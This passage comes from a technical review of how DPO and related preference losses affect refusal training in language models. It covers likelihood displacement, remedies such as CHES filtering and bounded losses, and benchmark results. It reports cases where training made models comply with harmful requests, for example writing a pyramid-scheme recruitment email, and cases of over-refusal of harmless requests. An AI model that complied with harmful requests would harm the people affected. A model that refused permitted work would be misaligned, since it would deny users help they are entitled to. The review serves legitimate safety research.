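change in log π(r | x) ≈ C (a·b − ‖b‖²).

Each answer's change depends on the other's gradient through the inner product a·b, an effect called gradient entanglement. The gap between the answers grows by C‖a − b‖², so it never shrinks, but it can grow in three ways.

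| Inner product | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Below both ‖a‖² and ‖b‖² | Rises | Falls |
| Between them, with ‖a‖² smaller | Falls | Falls further |
| Between them, with ‖b‖² smaller | Rises further | Rises |

The No and Never example falls into the middle row. The gradient of each token's log-probability with respect to the hidden state is the token's vector minus the average vector, (−0.5, 1). That gives a = (−0.5, 0) and b = (−1.5, 0), so a·b = 0.75, which is between ‖a‖² = 0.25 and ‖b‖² = 2.25. The chosen token's log-probability therefore changes at a rate of 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. This agrees with the theorem of Razin and colleagues, which is the same calculation for one kind of model.

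Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected gradient was often the larger one, which leads to the outcome in the middle row. On a dataset of summaries, chosen and rejected answers both became less likely under DPO. The outcome in the bottom row is a separate danger for safety training, because a harmful rejected answer becomes more likely while the loss falls.

Equivalently, the chosen answer loses probability when the cosine of the angle between the gradients exceeds ‖a‖/‖b‖. Longer answers usually have larger gradients. If a harmful answer's gradient is four times as large as the refusal's, a cosine above 0.25 is enough to make the refusal less likely. Displacement could therefore occur in decisive pairs with short refusals, even though the two answers have opposite meanings. The unnormalized CHES score also implies this.

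Because SimPO averages over tokens, the chosen answer rises as long as a·b is below (|r|/|c|)‖a‖². For a 20-token refusal and a 400-token harmful answer, this limit is 20 times as high as under DPO. The condition for the harmful answer to fall also becomes 20 times as strict, so SimPO protects the refusal partly by increasing the risk that both answers rise.

Yuan and colleagues also explain why similar wording causes trouble. If "I can't help with that" is chosen over "I won't help with that", training raises "can't" and lowers "won't". The words after that are the same in both answers, so training pushes them up in one and down in the other. If the model gives the next word probability 0.9 after "can't" and 0.8 after "won't", the upward push is 0.1 and the downward push is 0.2, so the word loses probability overall. Their theorem assumes that the model is more confident in the shared words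 after the chosen token, and that the two contexts share the same scores. Under these assumptions, a longer shared ending means a larger fall.

They tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short statements. When the answers were single words, the chosen one became more likely. When both answers continued with the same words, the chosen answer became less likely, and it fell further when the shared ending was longer. The gradients for the two answers pointed in opposing directions at the words that differed, but overlapped when taken over the whole answers. Training on a pair can therefore teach the model the right distinction at one token and still make the whole chosen answer less likely.

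### Which answers gain

All three accounts agree that the margin can grow while the chosen answer becomes less likely, and that the push against the rejected answer is responsible. They differ about where the probability goes:

- Under the squeezing effect, it goes to whatever the model already favored, almost regardless of the pair. A model that mostly refuses would shift to its favorite refusal, and one that mostly complies would comply more.
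- In the analysis of Razin and colleagues, it depends on the difference between the two answers. A pair of refusals can therefore increase compliance even in a model that usually refuses.
- Gradient entanglement covers only the two answers in the pair. The same calculation can be extended to a third answer, whose log-probability changes by about C times the inner product of its own gradient with a − b, but someone has to choose that answer and measure its gradient.

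Ren and Sutherland write that Razin and colleagues' conclusions align well with their own, but this understates the difference. The "No" and "Never" experiments distinguish the two explanations fairly well. "No" was usually the most likely token before training, so squeezing alone should have raised its probability further, but it fell and the probability of "Yes" often rose. The refusal results support the same conclusion, since models that mostly refused began to comply more after training on data dominated by pairs of refusals.

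The evidence is less decisive for long answers. Razin and colleagues have a theorem about which whole answers gain probability, but the signs of its coefficients are hard to predict, so we cannot use it to predict whether training on a pair of refusals will favor another refusal or a harmful answer. Both mechanisms could also operate in the same answer. The difference between the two answers in a pair could determine whether the model starts by refusing or complying, and squeezing could then make the model more confident in its usual wording from that point on.

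## What experiments on refusal training show

Razin and colleagues tested their account of likelihood displacement first with one-word answers to a single prompt and then with real refusals. The second experiment is the clearest known case of DPO making a model less safe while training it only to refuse. Later studies also found that very similar answers make poor training pairs, but they reported models that became safer even as their chosen answers lost probability.

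### One prompt and one word

In the first experiment, each prompt gives a statement and asks whether the model would say it. Some of the statements express the view that the end justifies the means. After a short round of SFT on 1,000 such prompts, Razin and colleagues picked one prompt at random and ran DPO on it for 100 steps with β = 0.1. They repeated this ten times for each pair of words and counted only the runs in which the loss never rose.

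| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall of chosen word | Change from start to step 100 | Opposed or hesitant words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | +0.18 | none |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | not reported | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | +0.71 | none |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | +0.84 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | not reported | none |
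| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | +0.86 | Maybe, No, Never |

The falls range from 0.21 to 0.96, but each is the largest drop between any two steps, not necessarily from the first. In four of the six settings, the chosen word was more probable after 100 steps than at the start. With OLMo, the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.87 in the first five steps and then lost most of that gain, mainly to versions of "yes" with a space in front, which the model treats as separate tokens. The paper's formal definition of displacement compares the start of training with the end, so these four settings do not meet it.

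Training on "No" over "Never" did raise "Yes", but only briefly. With OLMo, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average after five steps, and it was among the biggest gainers in all eight stable runs. By step 25, versions of "no" had taken nearly all the probability. With Gemma, words of agreement were among the top gainers in only a few runs, though they gained more often in runs without SFT or with IPO.

In half of the OLMo runs, "No" was also among the words that rose most at step five, so "Yes" was not rising at its expense. These runs are therefore weaker evidence against Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect than they first appear. If "Yes" was already the more likely word when training began, squeezing alone could have raised it.

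With IPO, the largest falls ranged from 0.01 to 0.87, and three of the six were 0.04 or less. IPO needed a tenth of DPO's learning rate to stay stable, so the smaller falls are weak evidence about the loss itself. When trained on "No" over "Never", OLMo again moved towards "Yes", by 0.50 after 25 steps, before versions of "no" became dominant.

### How DPO made two models refuse less

For the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, which already refused most harmful requests. They took 435 prompts from SORRY-Bench and trained each model on pairs of its own answers to 85% of them. In most pairs both answers were refusals, and a reward model selected the preferred answer. Selecting it at random gave similar results, so the reward model's ranking of refusals did not cause them.

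DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. One training prompt was a request for an email to recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama's two original answers were both refusals in almost the same words, but after training on the preference between them, Llama wrote the email.

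The data contained only harmful prompts, so no preference pairs trained the models to be helpful. The usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness therefore cannot explain the drop.

The team then trained separately on pairs of two refusals and pairs of two compliant answers. Each lowered refusal rates about as much as the full dataset did. The result for refusal pairs fits the idea that displaced probability moves to answers with the opposite meaning. The result for compliant pairs fits it less well, because moving probability away from compliant answers should, if anything, favor refusing.

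The fragility of safety training could explain both results more simply. Other researchers had already found that supervised training on apparently harmless data can weaken safety training. Razin and colleagues also chose the largest learning rate, out of five, that still lowered the training loss, which makes such damage more likely. The similarity of the answers could still matter, since pairs of similar answers offer little to offset the damage.

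### Comparing the remedies

Razin and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES score, which measures how similar the two answers' hidden states are. The second was to add a supervised term that directly rewards the chosen answer. The third was to replace the sampled answers with human-labeled ones from SORRY-Bench, always preferring a refusal to a compliant answer. The table shows the average change in the chosen answers' log-probability and the effect on refusals.

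| DPO training | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large drop |
| All pairs, supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No drop |
| Human-labeled answers | +54.6 | +24.9 | No drop |
| 5% of pairs with lowest CHES | −45.7 | −27.7 | Larger gain than with supervised term |

Filtering did better on refusals than the supervised term did, even though the chosen answers still lost 28 to 46 nats of log-probability. A fall in the chosen refusal's probability is therefore not enough to make a model comply. Compliance depends on which answers gain probability, and after filtering these must have been mostly other refusals. IPO gave the same pattern, with chosen answers losing 29 to 46 nats after filtering and 66 to 73 without it.

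The team tuned the strength of the supervised term to give the highest refusal rate on the training prompts, so the comparison was fair in that respect. The term was still at a disadvantage in this dataset because it rewarded compliance when both sampled answers complied. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) also reports that a supervised term largely prevents the decline in chosen answers, but the paper does not test the same training without the term.

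The evidence for CHES filtering is incomplete because the filtered run also involved far less training. The training set had about 370 prompts, so the 5% kept after filtering is about 18 pairs. With a batch size of 32 and one pass through the data, the full dataset gives 12 updates and the filtered one gives a single update. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs, which gives at most two updates, also worked, but keeping more made refusal rates fall. Less training could explain why the filtered models' refusal rates didn't fall, but not why they rose. Training on a random 5% of the pairs would separate the effect of filtering from the effect of less training.

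The run that used human-labeled answers has a similar problem. The same tuning rule set its learning rate to one fifth of the other runs' rate, so its better result may be partly due to the lower rate.

The tests on general preference data support CHES better, since higher scores were associated with larger drops in the chosen answers' probability. In the lowest-scoring groups of 512 pairs, that probability rose. A simpler similarity measure, the dot product of the two answers' final hidden states, did not predict the drops.

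For refusals, a developer may not need the score. Same-type pairs tended to have higher scores than decisive ones, and the judge model had already labeled each answer as a refusal or not. A developer could use those labels to keep only the decisive pairs, which could leave more data than the 5% filter.

The experiment covers two fairly small models and one benchmark. It does not test for over-refusal, so the filtered models may have become more likely to refuse all requests, including harmless ones. Razin and colleagues do not claim that DPO always has this effect, and they note that DPO often works well for general instruction following.

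### Learning from ambiguous pairs instead of dropping them

Discarding 95% of the data is expensive, and pairs of similar answers may still contain useful information. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, propose a way to use them without a preference loss. Their method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the model and keeps track of which ones help:

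1. Call a pair ambiguous if the reference model's log-probabilities for the two answers are within 3 nats of each other. Train on the other pairs with DPO.
2. For a batch of ambiguous pairs, try between 1,600 and 1,800 small random shifts of the weights in the model's output layer.
3. Count a shift as a success if it makes the chosen answers more likely and the rejected answers less likely, on average.
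4. Move the weights towards the successful shifts and away from the others, changing only the entries with the largest values. Skip the batch if 20% or fewer of the shifts succeed.

The size of the step is proportional to the share of successes, which takes the place of DPO's gradient weight. For a single pair, both the share and the direction follow from the gradients of the two log-probabilities, a for the chosen answer and b for the rejected one. If θ is the angle between them and the shifts are small, the share of successes is θ/360°. The average direction, before the method drops the smaller entries, is proportional to

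a/‖a‖ − b/‖b‖.

DPO moves along a − b, where a and b are the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities, so a large b can lower the chosen answer's log-probability. ComPO in effect scales both gradients to the same length before subtracting. A small step then changes the chosen answer's log-probability in proportion to ‖a‖(1 − cos θ), which is never negative, where θ is the angle between the gradients. Ordinary backpropagation could compute this direction without ComPO's random shifts.

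By the formula, the share falls to 20% when the angle between a pair's gradients is 72°, so ComPO skips any pair with a smaller angle. The two answers in these pairs are the hardest to move apart, so ComPO still filters out some of the most similar pairs.

Training only the output layer probably helps too, since DPO then cannot lower the probability of a one-word chosen answer. DPO with the same restriction would therefore be a useful baseline.

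Chen and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback and compared their answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2, correcting for length. Llama 3 8B's win rate was 32.6% after DPO on all pairs and 32.9% after DPO without the ambiguous pairs. Adding ComPO to the latter raised it to 35.8%. Mistral 7B's win rates were 24.1%, 23.9% and 26.2%, respectively. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts scored without a length correction, ComPO lowered Mistral's win rate from 14.4% to 10.5%.

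Dropping the ambiguous pairs made almost no difference. In another test on Mistral, ComPO reached about 27% whether or not the earlier DPO stage had included those pairs. These results don't necessarily contradict the finding that similar pairs damaged refusals, because the two definitions of similarity differ. A refusal and a harmful answer can happen to have nearly the same log-probability, and two refusals of different lengths can be much more than 3 nats apart. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion is imperfect and suggest that CHES might work better.

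The evidence that ComPO avoids displacement comes from repeated trials on one preference pair for each of two models. In the clearest trial, the log-probability of the chosen answer rose by 0.033 nats and that of the rejected answer fell by 0.11. All the benchmarks measure general answer quality, so it is unknown whether the method can teach refusals.

### Whether a model should learn from its own answers

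Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded in *More is Less* that a model's own answers make good training data, although the refusal experiment might suggest the opposite. They applied SFT on general and safety data to six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then ran DPO with β = 0.1 on preference pairs. The pairs used the same 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and differed only in the source of the answers. GPT-4o judged the trained models on 100 prompts from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

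The table gives attack success rates. A reward model picked the best and worst answers, either from the answers of eleven models ("pool") or from several answers by the model being trained ("own answers").

| Model | GPT-4o chosen, own rejected | Pool | Original dataset pairs | Own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 25% | 22% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 30% | 27% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 30% | 4% | 4% | 1% |
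| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 52% | 5% | 25% | 3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 66% | 30% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% | 39% | 41% | 29% |

With only 100 prompts, the smaller differences could be chance, but the gap between the first and last columns is far too large to be due to chance. The source of the data made little difference on general benchmarks.

GPT-4o's answers may have worked so badly because the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, whereas with the models' own answers it declined slowly. A DPO loss of 0.01 means a gradient weight of about 0.01, so most of the training had almost no effect. Wang and colleagues argue that the models learned to recognize superficial features of the chosen answers rather than what makes an answer safe. A simple linear classifier could separate GPT-4o's answers from the models' own almost perfectly. In a related setup, matching the answers' length or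 relevance to the prompt did not help, nor did cleaning up their formatting, so it is still unknown which features the models learned to recognize.

In that related setup, the chosen answers came from PKU-SafeRLHF and the rejected ones from the model itself. Attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 22% for the original pairs. The chosen answers were the same, so the difference must come from the rejected ones. Most of the chosen answers in this dataset are unsafe, and the setup did not prevent them from being ranked above safer answers from the model, so wrongly ordered pairs are a likely cause.

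Differences in how the answer pairs were built may explain why the two experiments led to different conclusions. Razin and colleagues sampled only two answers from models that mostly refused, so most pairs were nearly identical in meaning. Wang and colleagues started from less thoroughly trained models and picked the best and worst of several answers, which should give a clearer contrast in safety without a difference in style. In the human-labeled data that worked for Razin and colleagues, both chosen and rejected answers came from many models, so style was a much less reliable clue to the label than when GPT-4o wrote every chosen answer.

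Across all their datasets, Wang and colleagues found the lowest attack success when the classifier could separate chosen from rejected answers moderately well. This fits both sets of results. The model learns little about safety, or learns the wrong thing, from pairs that are too similar. When pairs differ too obviously in style, the loss saturates before the model has learned to refuse.

A low attack success rate in these experiments does not always mean that the model refuses. An attack counted as successful only if GPT-4o gave the answer the highest of five harm scores. After Llama 2 was trained on its own answers, its attack success rate was 10% by this measure, but 66% by a cruder measure that looks for standard refusal phrases. Many of its answers must have been harmless without containing a standard refusal.

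### Models that became safer despite displacement

Cherednichenko and Klypa found that the probability of chosen answers fell sharply when they trained Gemma 2 with DPO and SafeDPO. Across the models they tested, both methods were still among the best at preventing harmful answers, but they increased over-refusal and lowered answer quality. IPO largely avoided over-refusal but made the models only slightly safer.

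This is almost the opposite of what Razin and colleagues found in their refusal experiment, although the chosen answers lost probability in both experiments. The results probably differ because the lost probability went to different kinds of answers. If it moves from one refusal to many others, the model can become safer and also start refusing harmless requests. Cherednichenko and Klypa attribute the over-refusal to the model drifting too far from the reference model, which is compatible with this explanation.

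DPO can also fail without making a model less safe. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* reports that its model kept complying with unsafe requests after DPO, and that supervised training on safe answers, mixed with general data, taught it to refuse. On 218 held-out safety prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the final model's rate of safe answers had a lower end of 94.1%, above the upper end for each of the four other Portuguese models tested.

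## The view that the loss must protect the refusal's own probability

When the refusal's probability falls, other answers become more likely, and whether the model complies depends on which ones. Several teams therefore want the loss to control the refusal's own probability as well as its lead over the harmful answer. Most of them tested only general answer quality. Safety results are available for two losses designed for safety, Suan and B-DPO, and they only partly support the idea.

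### Why the margin is an incomplete target

A probability cannot exceed one, which limits how much a refusal can add to the margin. Suppose the reference model assigns probability 0.4 to a refusal and 0.1 to a harmful answer. Making the refusal certain would widen the log-probability gap by 0.9 nats. Making the harmful answer a thousand times less likely would widen it by 6.9 nats, and further reductions can widen it without limit. With β = 0.1, a margin of 4 requires 40 nats, at least 39 of which must come from lowering the harmful answer's probability. When a refusal is already fairly likely, the margin therefore mostly measures how far the harmful answer's probability has fallen.

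Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that, for a single pair, any policy that gives the rejected answer zero probability minimizes the DPO loss, even if it gives the chosen answer only 0.1 and unrelated text the remaining 0.9. They trained a small Qwen2.5 model on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 passes. Under DPO, the combined probability of the two answers in a pair fell, so the total probability of other text must have risen.

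Mouiche and Bahi measured these shifts on HH-RLHF with the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. DPO widened the gap by 14.5 nats, but the chosen answers lost 11.9 nats and a set of unrelated responses lost 27.6. IPO did much worse by the margin, widening it by only 8.5 nats, but the corresponding losses were only about 1 and 7.8 nats. But with LLaMA 7B, the chosen answers lost only 0.06 nats on the same dataset and gained 1.1 on UltraFeedback, so some models may need no protection.

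### A stronger pull on the refusal

DPO multiplies the gradients of both answers by the same coefficient, βσ(−m). The simplest way to favor the refusal is to add a supervised term:

L = −log σ(m) − α log π(c | x).

The coefficient on the chosen answer becomes βσ(−m) + α, while the rejected answer's stays at βσ(−m). With the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the supervised term's weight starts at 20 times DPO's. DPO's weight then shrinks as m grows, while α stays constant. The refusal's own gradient still shrinks as the refusal becomes likely. The same happens under DOOR, which drops the DPO loss.

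The result depends heavily on α. Cho and colleagues plotted the loss for one pair and found that values of 0.1 or less did not fix DPO's problem, while a value of 10 pulled the model far from the reference. In their 100-pass run with α = 1, the probability of the chosen answers approached 1, and the model ended up almost as far from the reference as under DPO. Asked to solve X² + 3 = 12, it wrote a long string of meaningless fractions. Few developers would train for 100 passes, so the run mainly shows the method's behavior in the limit. In the refusal experiment on SORRY-Bench prompts, however, a supervised term prevented the drop in refusal rates.

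DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Cho and colleagues credit to Pal and colleagues, adds a pull only when it is needed. It subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen answer is less likely than under the reference model:

L = −log σ(m′), where m′ = m − βλ max(0, −g(c)).

When the chosen answer's probability is below its reference value, DPOP weights that answer's gradient by β(1 + λ)σ(−m′) and the rejected answer's by βσ(−m′). At the usual setting of λ = 5, the first weight is six times the second, which counters gradient entanglement. When the harmful answer's gradient is four times as large as the refusal's, DPO lowers the refusal's probability if the cosine between the two gradients exceeds 0.25. DPOP raises that limit to 1.5, which no cosine can exceed, so a small step on this pair must raise the refusal's probability.

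The extra pull disappears once the refusal is back at its reference probability, and DPOP then behaves exactly like DPO. In a toy experiment by Cho and colleagues, with four prompts and four possible answers each, DPOP kept the chosen answer's probability from falling but barely raised it, while some answers outside the pairs still gained probability. DPOP is adequate for a model that already refuses, but it does little for one whose refusals start out unlikely.

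Cho and colleagues did not test safety with either method. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, the small Qwen2.5 model scored 25.3 with DPO, 26.0 with the supervised term and 26.5 with DPOP. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 72.7, 73.5 and 72.5, respectively.

### A weaker push on the harmful answer

Other losses leave the chosen half alone and weaken the rejected half. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected answer's growth by a constant f slightly below 1:

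L = −log σ(β(g(c) − f g(r))).

The coefficient on the rejected answer is then f times the coefficient on the chosen one. A value such as 0.95 hardly changes a single step, but the effect accumulates. If both answers lose 200 nats of log-probability, DPO's margin stays at zero, so its loss does not change. With f = 0.95 and β = 0.1, the same decline produces a margin of −1, so the loss rises and the gradient pushes the chosen answer's probability up more strongly.

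Their theorem describes what this costs. Let a and b be the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities. Compared with a DPO step from the same point and with the same weight, a DPO-Shift step changes two quantities:

- The chosen answer's log-probability differs by a positive factor times (1 − f) a·b.
- A smoothed measure of how often pairs have a positive margin differs by a positive factor times (1 − f)(a·b − ‖b‖²).

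When the gradients overlap but b is larger, the first quantity rises and the second falls. On UltraFeedback, a·b was positive for 71.4% of pairs and the second expression was negative for 81.7%, so most pairs involve this trade-off. When a·b is negative, both quantities get worse. That could happen in decisive refusal pairs, whose answers have little in common, and DPO-Shift would then weaken training on the pairs that teach refusal. Yang, Jiang and colleagues point out that f above 1 would help in these cases, but when they trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback with f = 1.05, the model soon produced unreadable text.

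With f = 0.95, Llama 3 8B had a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) of 4.5 on the chosen answers in held-out data, compared with 19.0 after DPO. On MT-Bench, which scores general conversation out of ten, the best fixed value of f scored 6.74, DPO scored 6.51, and f = 0.5 scored only 6.12. The paper includes no safety test. In Mouiche and Bahi's experiment on Pythia, DPO-Shift barely helped, with a loss of 10.6 nats for the chosen answers instead of 11.9.

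Bounded DPO, the method that Cho and colleagues propose, limits how much a falling harmful answer can contribute. It replaces the rejected answer's probability with a mixture of the policy and the reference model:

q = λπ(r | x) + (1 − λ)π₀(r | x),

L = −log σ(β(g(c) − log(q/π₀(r | x)))).

If M is the expression inside σ, the coefficient on the chosen answer is βσ(−M) and the coefficient on the rejected, harmful answer is βσ(−M) × λπ(r | x)/q. The second coefficient approaches zero as π(r | x) does.

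The mixture also sets a floor under the refusal:

1. At the start, π(c | x)/q equals π₀(c | x)/π₀(r | x).
2. If the pair's loss never rises, this ratio never falls below its starting value.
3. Since q is always at least (1 − λ)π₀(r | x), the refusal's probability is always at least (1 − λ)π₀(c | x).

With the recommended λ of 0.5, a refusal can therefore lose at most half its probability. The proof covers one pair trained alone. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on one refusal rises, and the bound then no longer holds for that refusal.

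The bound makes this loss close to supervised training. With λ = 0.5, a harmful answer can add at most 0.69 nats to the gap, and a refusal that starts at probability 0.6 can add at most another 0.51. With β = 0.1, M therefore cannot exceed 0.12, and the gradient weight never falls below 0.47. The gradient that raises the refusal's probability stays almost as strong, while the one that lowers the harmful answer's probability shrinks by about 90% once that answer's log-probability has fallen by 3 nats. For a 200-token answer, that fall averages 0.015 nats per token, which is probably too little to remove much harmful behavior.

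Bounded DPO had the highest IFEval scores at both model sizes, scoring 27.2 and 74.3. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it solved 30.0%, compared with 27.5% for DPO and 26.9% for DPO with the supervised term. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once and tested no harmful prompts.

Mouiche and Bahi's method, Gate-DPO, weakens the push only on rejected answers that are already improbable. It multiplies the rejected answer's growth by a gate G between 0 and 1:

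L = −log σ(β(g(c) − G g(r))), where G = σ(50(s − 0.1)).

Here, s is the geometric mean of the rejected answer's token probabilities. The method treats G as a constant when computing gradients, so the rejected answer's coefficient is G times the chosen answer's. A second version bases the gate on the answer's least probable tokens, and at its default settings the gate never falls below 0.44.

The table compares these losses when the log-probability of a refusal has fallen by 10 nats and that of a harmful answer by 50, with β = 0.1. Each number is the factor, including β, that multiplies the answer's gradient.

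| Loss | Pull on the refusal | Push on the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| Supervised term, α = 1 | 1.0018 | 0.0018 |
| DPOP, λ = 5 | 0.44 | 0.073 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 0.0023 | 0.0022 |
| Bounded DPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.072 | almost 0 |
| Gate-DPO, G = 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.010 |

DPO has practically stopped training on this pair, although the refusal is about 22,000 times less likely than at the start. DPOP, bounded DPO and Gate-DPO all restore the training signal, because they do not fully count a margin that comes from the harmful answer becoming less likely, so they also remedy early saturation. Mouiche and Bahi confirmed this on Pythia, where the average coefficient fell by 43.5% over roughly the first 4,500 HH-RLHF training examples with DPO and by about 25% with Gate-DPO.

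In their tests, chosen answers gained probability under Gate-DPO in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. On Pythia with HH-RLHF, chosen answers gained 1.2 nats, and unrelated responses lost 1.4 instead of 27.6. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 rated the gated models' answers better in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but the test used only 30 prompts. Mouiche and Bahi leave the balance between safety and helpfulness to future work.

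The gate may have no effect on long harmful answers that the model itself wrote. Suppose such an answer has 200 tokens with an average probability of 0.8. Its gate reaches one half only when the average has fallen to 0.1, which lowers the answer's log-probability by 416 nats. By then, DPO's weight would be below 10⁻¹⁸. The method is better suited to answers from people or other models, because their tokens can start close to the threshold.

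### Changing the distance from the reference model

RLHF penalizes distance from the reference model, and DPO inherits its form from that penalty. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, change the penalty itself. Let t = π(y | x)/π₀(y | x). A whole family of distances averages some function f(t) over the reference model's answers. The usual one, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, has f(t) = t log t. Their loss, SquaredPO, uses

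f(t) = (log t)²/2.

The preference loss contains the derivative f′(t) for each answer. For the KL divergence, this is log t plus a constant that cancels, which gives DPO. For SquaredPO, it is (log t)/t, and since log t = g(y), the loss is

L = −log σ(M), where M = β(g(c)e^(−g(c)) − g(r)e^(−g(r))).

This is DPO with a separate β for each answer, which grows as the answer becomes less likely. Differentiating gives each answer the coefficient βσ(−M)(1 − g(y))e^(−g(y)), with a plus sign for the chosen answer and a minus sign for the rejected one. If a refusal's log-probability falls by 2 nats while the harmful answer's stays the same, the coefficient on the refusal becomes about 36 times as large as at the start, whereas DPO's would hardly change.

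Pipano and colleagues also establish a condition that f must meet for the loss to keep the probabilities of both answers from approaching zero. Meeting it does not guarantee that displacement won't occur. The KL function is lowest at t = 1/e, so an answer's contribution to the penalty falls as its probability drops to 37% of the reference value, whereas the SquaredPO function is lowest at t = 1 and rises as soon as an answer loses probability.

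The formula limits how much the loss can raise the probability of a new refusal. Once the chosen answer is more than e (about 2.7) times as likely as under the reference model, the factor 1 − g(c) becomes negative and the loss pushes the answer's probability back down. If a refusal started at one in a million and the model were trained only on that refusal's pair, its probability would stop near three in a million. The abstract reports that SquaredPO performs competitively with DPO and mentions no safety results.

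### How Suan weights pairs by current probabilities

Cherednichenko and Klypa designed their loss, Suan, by choosing the gradient first and then finding a loss that produces it. It has two parts. The first uses the current log-probability gap, d = log π(c | x) − log π(r | x), without subtracting the reference model's gap:

L = −log σ(d + τ) + β Σ log cosh(g(y)/2),

where the sum covers the two answers in the pair. The second part ties each answer to its reference probability, and β sets its strength.

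The gradient weight of the first part is σ(−d − τ), so a positive τ lowers the weight and makes it fade earlier. At the recommended setting, τ = 1, a pair whose answers are equally likely has a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5. The paper describes τ as controlling the preference margin, but the offsets in SimPO and SafeDPO raise the weight and make it fade later. The sign of τ is consistent between the paper's loss and gradient formulas.

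Using the current gap solves the problem of bad starting rankings. If a refusal starts 50 nats below the harmful answer, Suan's weight stays close to 1 while most of the gap closes and is still 0.27 when the two are equally probable, compared with 0.007 for DPO at β = 0.1. But Cherednichenko and Klypa's objection that DPO gives a pair of probable answers the same weight as a pair of improbable ones still applies, because Suan's weight also depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities.

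Length is a more serious problem, because a short refusal can be more probable than any particular long harmful answer, even in a model that almost always complies. If the refusal has a log-probability of −11 and the answer −45, d is 34 and Suan's weight is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the pair has no effect on training. DPO would give the same pair a starting weight of 1/2.

The tie to the reference adds −β(σ(g(y)) − 1/2) to each answer's coefficient. This raises the probability of answers that have fallen below the reference and lowers the probability of those that have risen above it. A standard squared penalty gets stronger the further an answer moves from the reference, so it can overwhelm the preference signal. The strength of Suan's tie never exceeds β/2, or 0.05 at the recommended β of 0.1.

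That small force still determines where training stops. For a harmful answer that has fallen far, the upward pull is 0.05 and the downward push is σ(−d − 1). They balance when d is about 1.9, where the refusal is about seven times as likely as the harmful answer. Beyond that point, Suan starts to raise the harmful answer's probability again, whereas DPO would keep lowering it for many more nats.

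### How Suan compares with DPO, IPO and SafeDPO

Cherednichenko and Klypa trained eight base models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, first on the Alpaca dataset to teach them to follow instructions, then for one pass over preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. The table averages their results over the eight models. Attack success is also an average over four sets of harmful prompts, and quality is the average score out of 5 that a judge model gave on three general benchmarks.

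| Training | Attack success | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 41.8% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.05 |
| DPO | 6.1% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.69 |
| IPO | 26.1% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 3.98 |
| SafeDPO | 3.6% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 2.70 |
| Suan | 11.7% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.16 |

Models trained with Suan are less safe than those trained with DPO or SafeDPO, but they refuse far fewer harmless requests. DPO had lower attack success than Suan in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and prompt set, and SafeDPO did in all 32. However, the Mistral models trained with DPO and SafeDPO both declined to explain how to create a harmless virtual virus for educational purposes, for example, while the one trained with Suan gave the steps.

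Suan's most impressive result is its comparison with IPO. The two methods produce nearly the same over-refusal, but attacks succeed less than half as often on models trained with Suan. This makes it unlikely that Suan avoids over-refusal merely by changing the model less. In a separate run on Gemma 2, Suan largely avoided the fall in the probability of chosen answers that occurred with DPO and SafeDPO.

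The comparison favors Suan in some ways. Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned τ and β for Suan but used the published default settings for the other losses. They chose τ using AlpacaEval, Malicious Instruct and XSTest, which are also in the final evaluation. The choice of τ probably matters little, since values from 0.5 to 3 gave attack success between 9.8% and 12.3% and over-refusal between 7.0% and 9.1%. When they varied β for Suan, DPO and SafeDPO on Llama 3.1, Suan had less over-refusal and higher quality throughout.

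SafeDPO's quality score of 2.70 suggests that its default settings did not suit this training setup. The paper marks some of the safety scores as meaningless because the model's output had deteriorated. The tests used harmful requests without jailbreak attacks, which Cherednichenko and Klypa leave to future work. Jailbreaks might succeed more often against Suan than against DPO, because with Suan they only have to overcome a sevenfold preference for refusing.

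### B-DPO and the opposite adjustment

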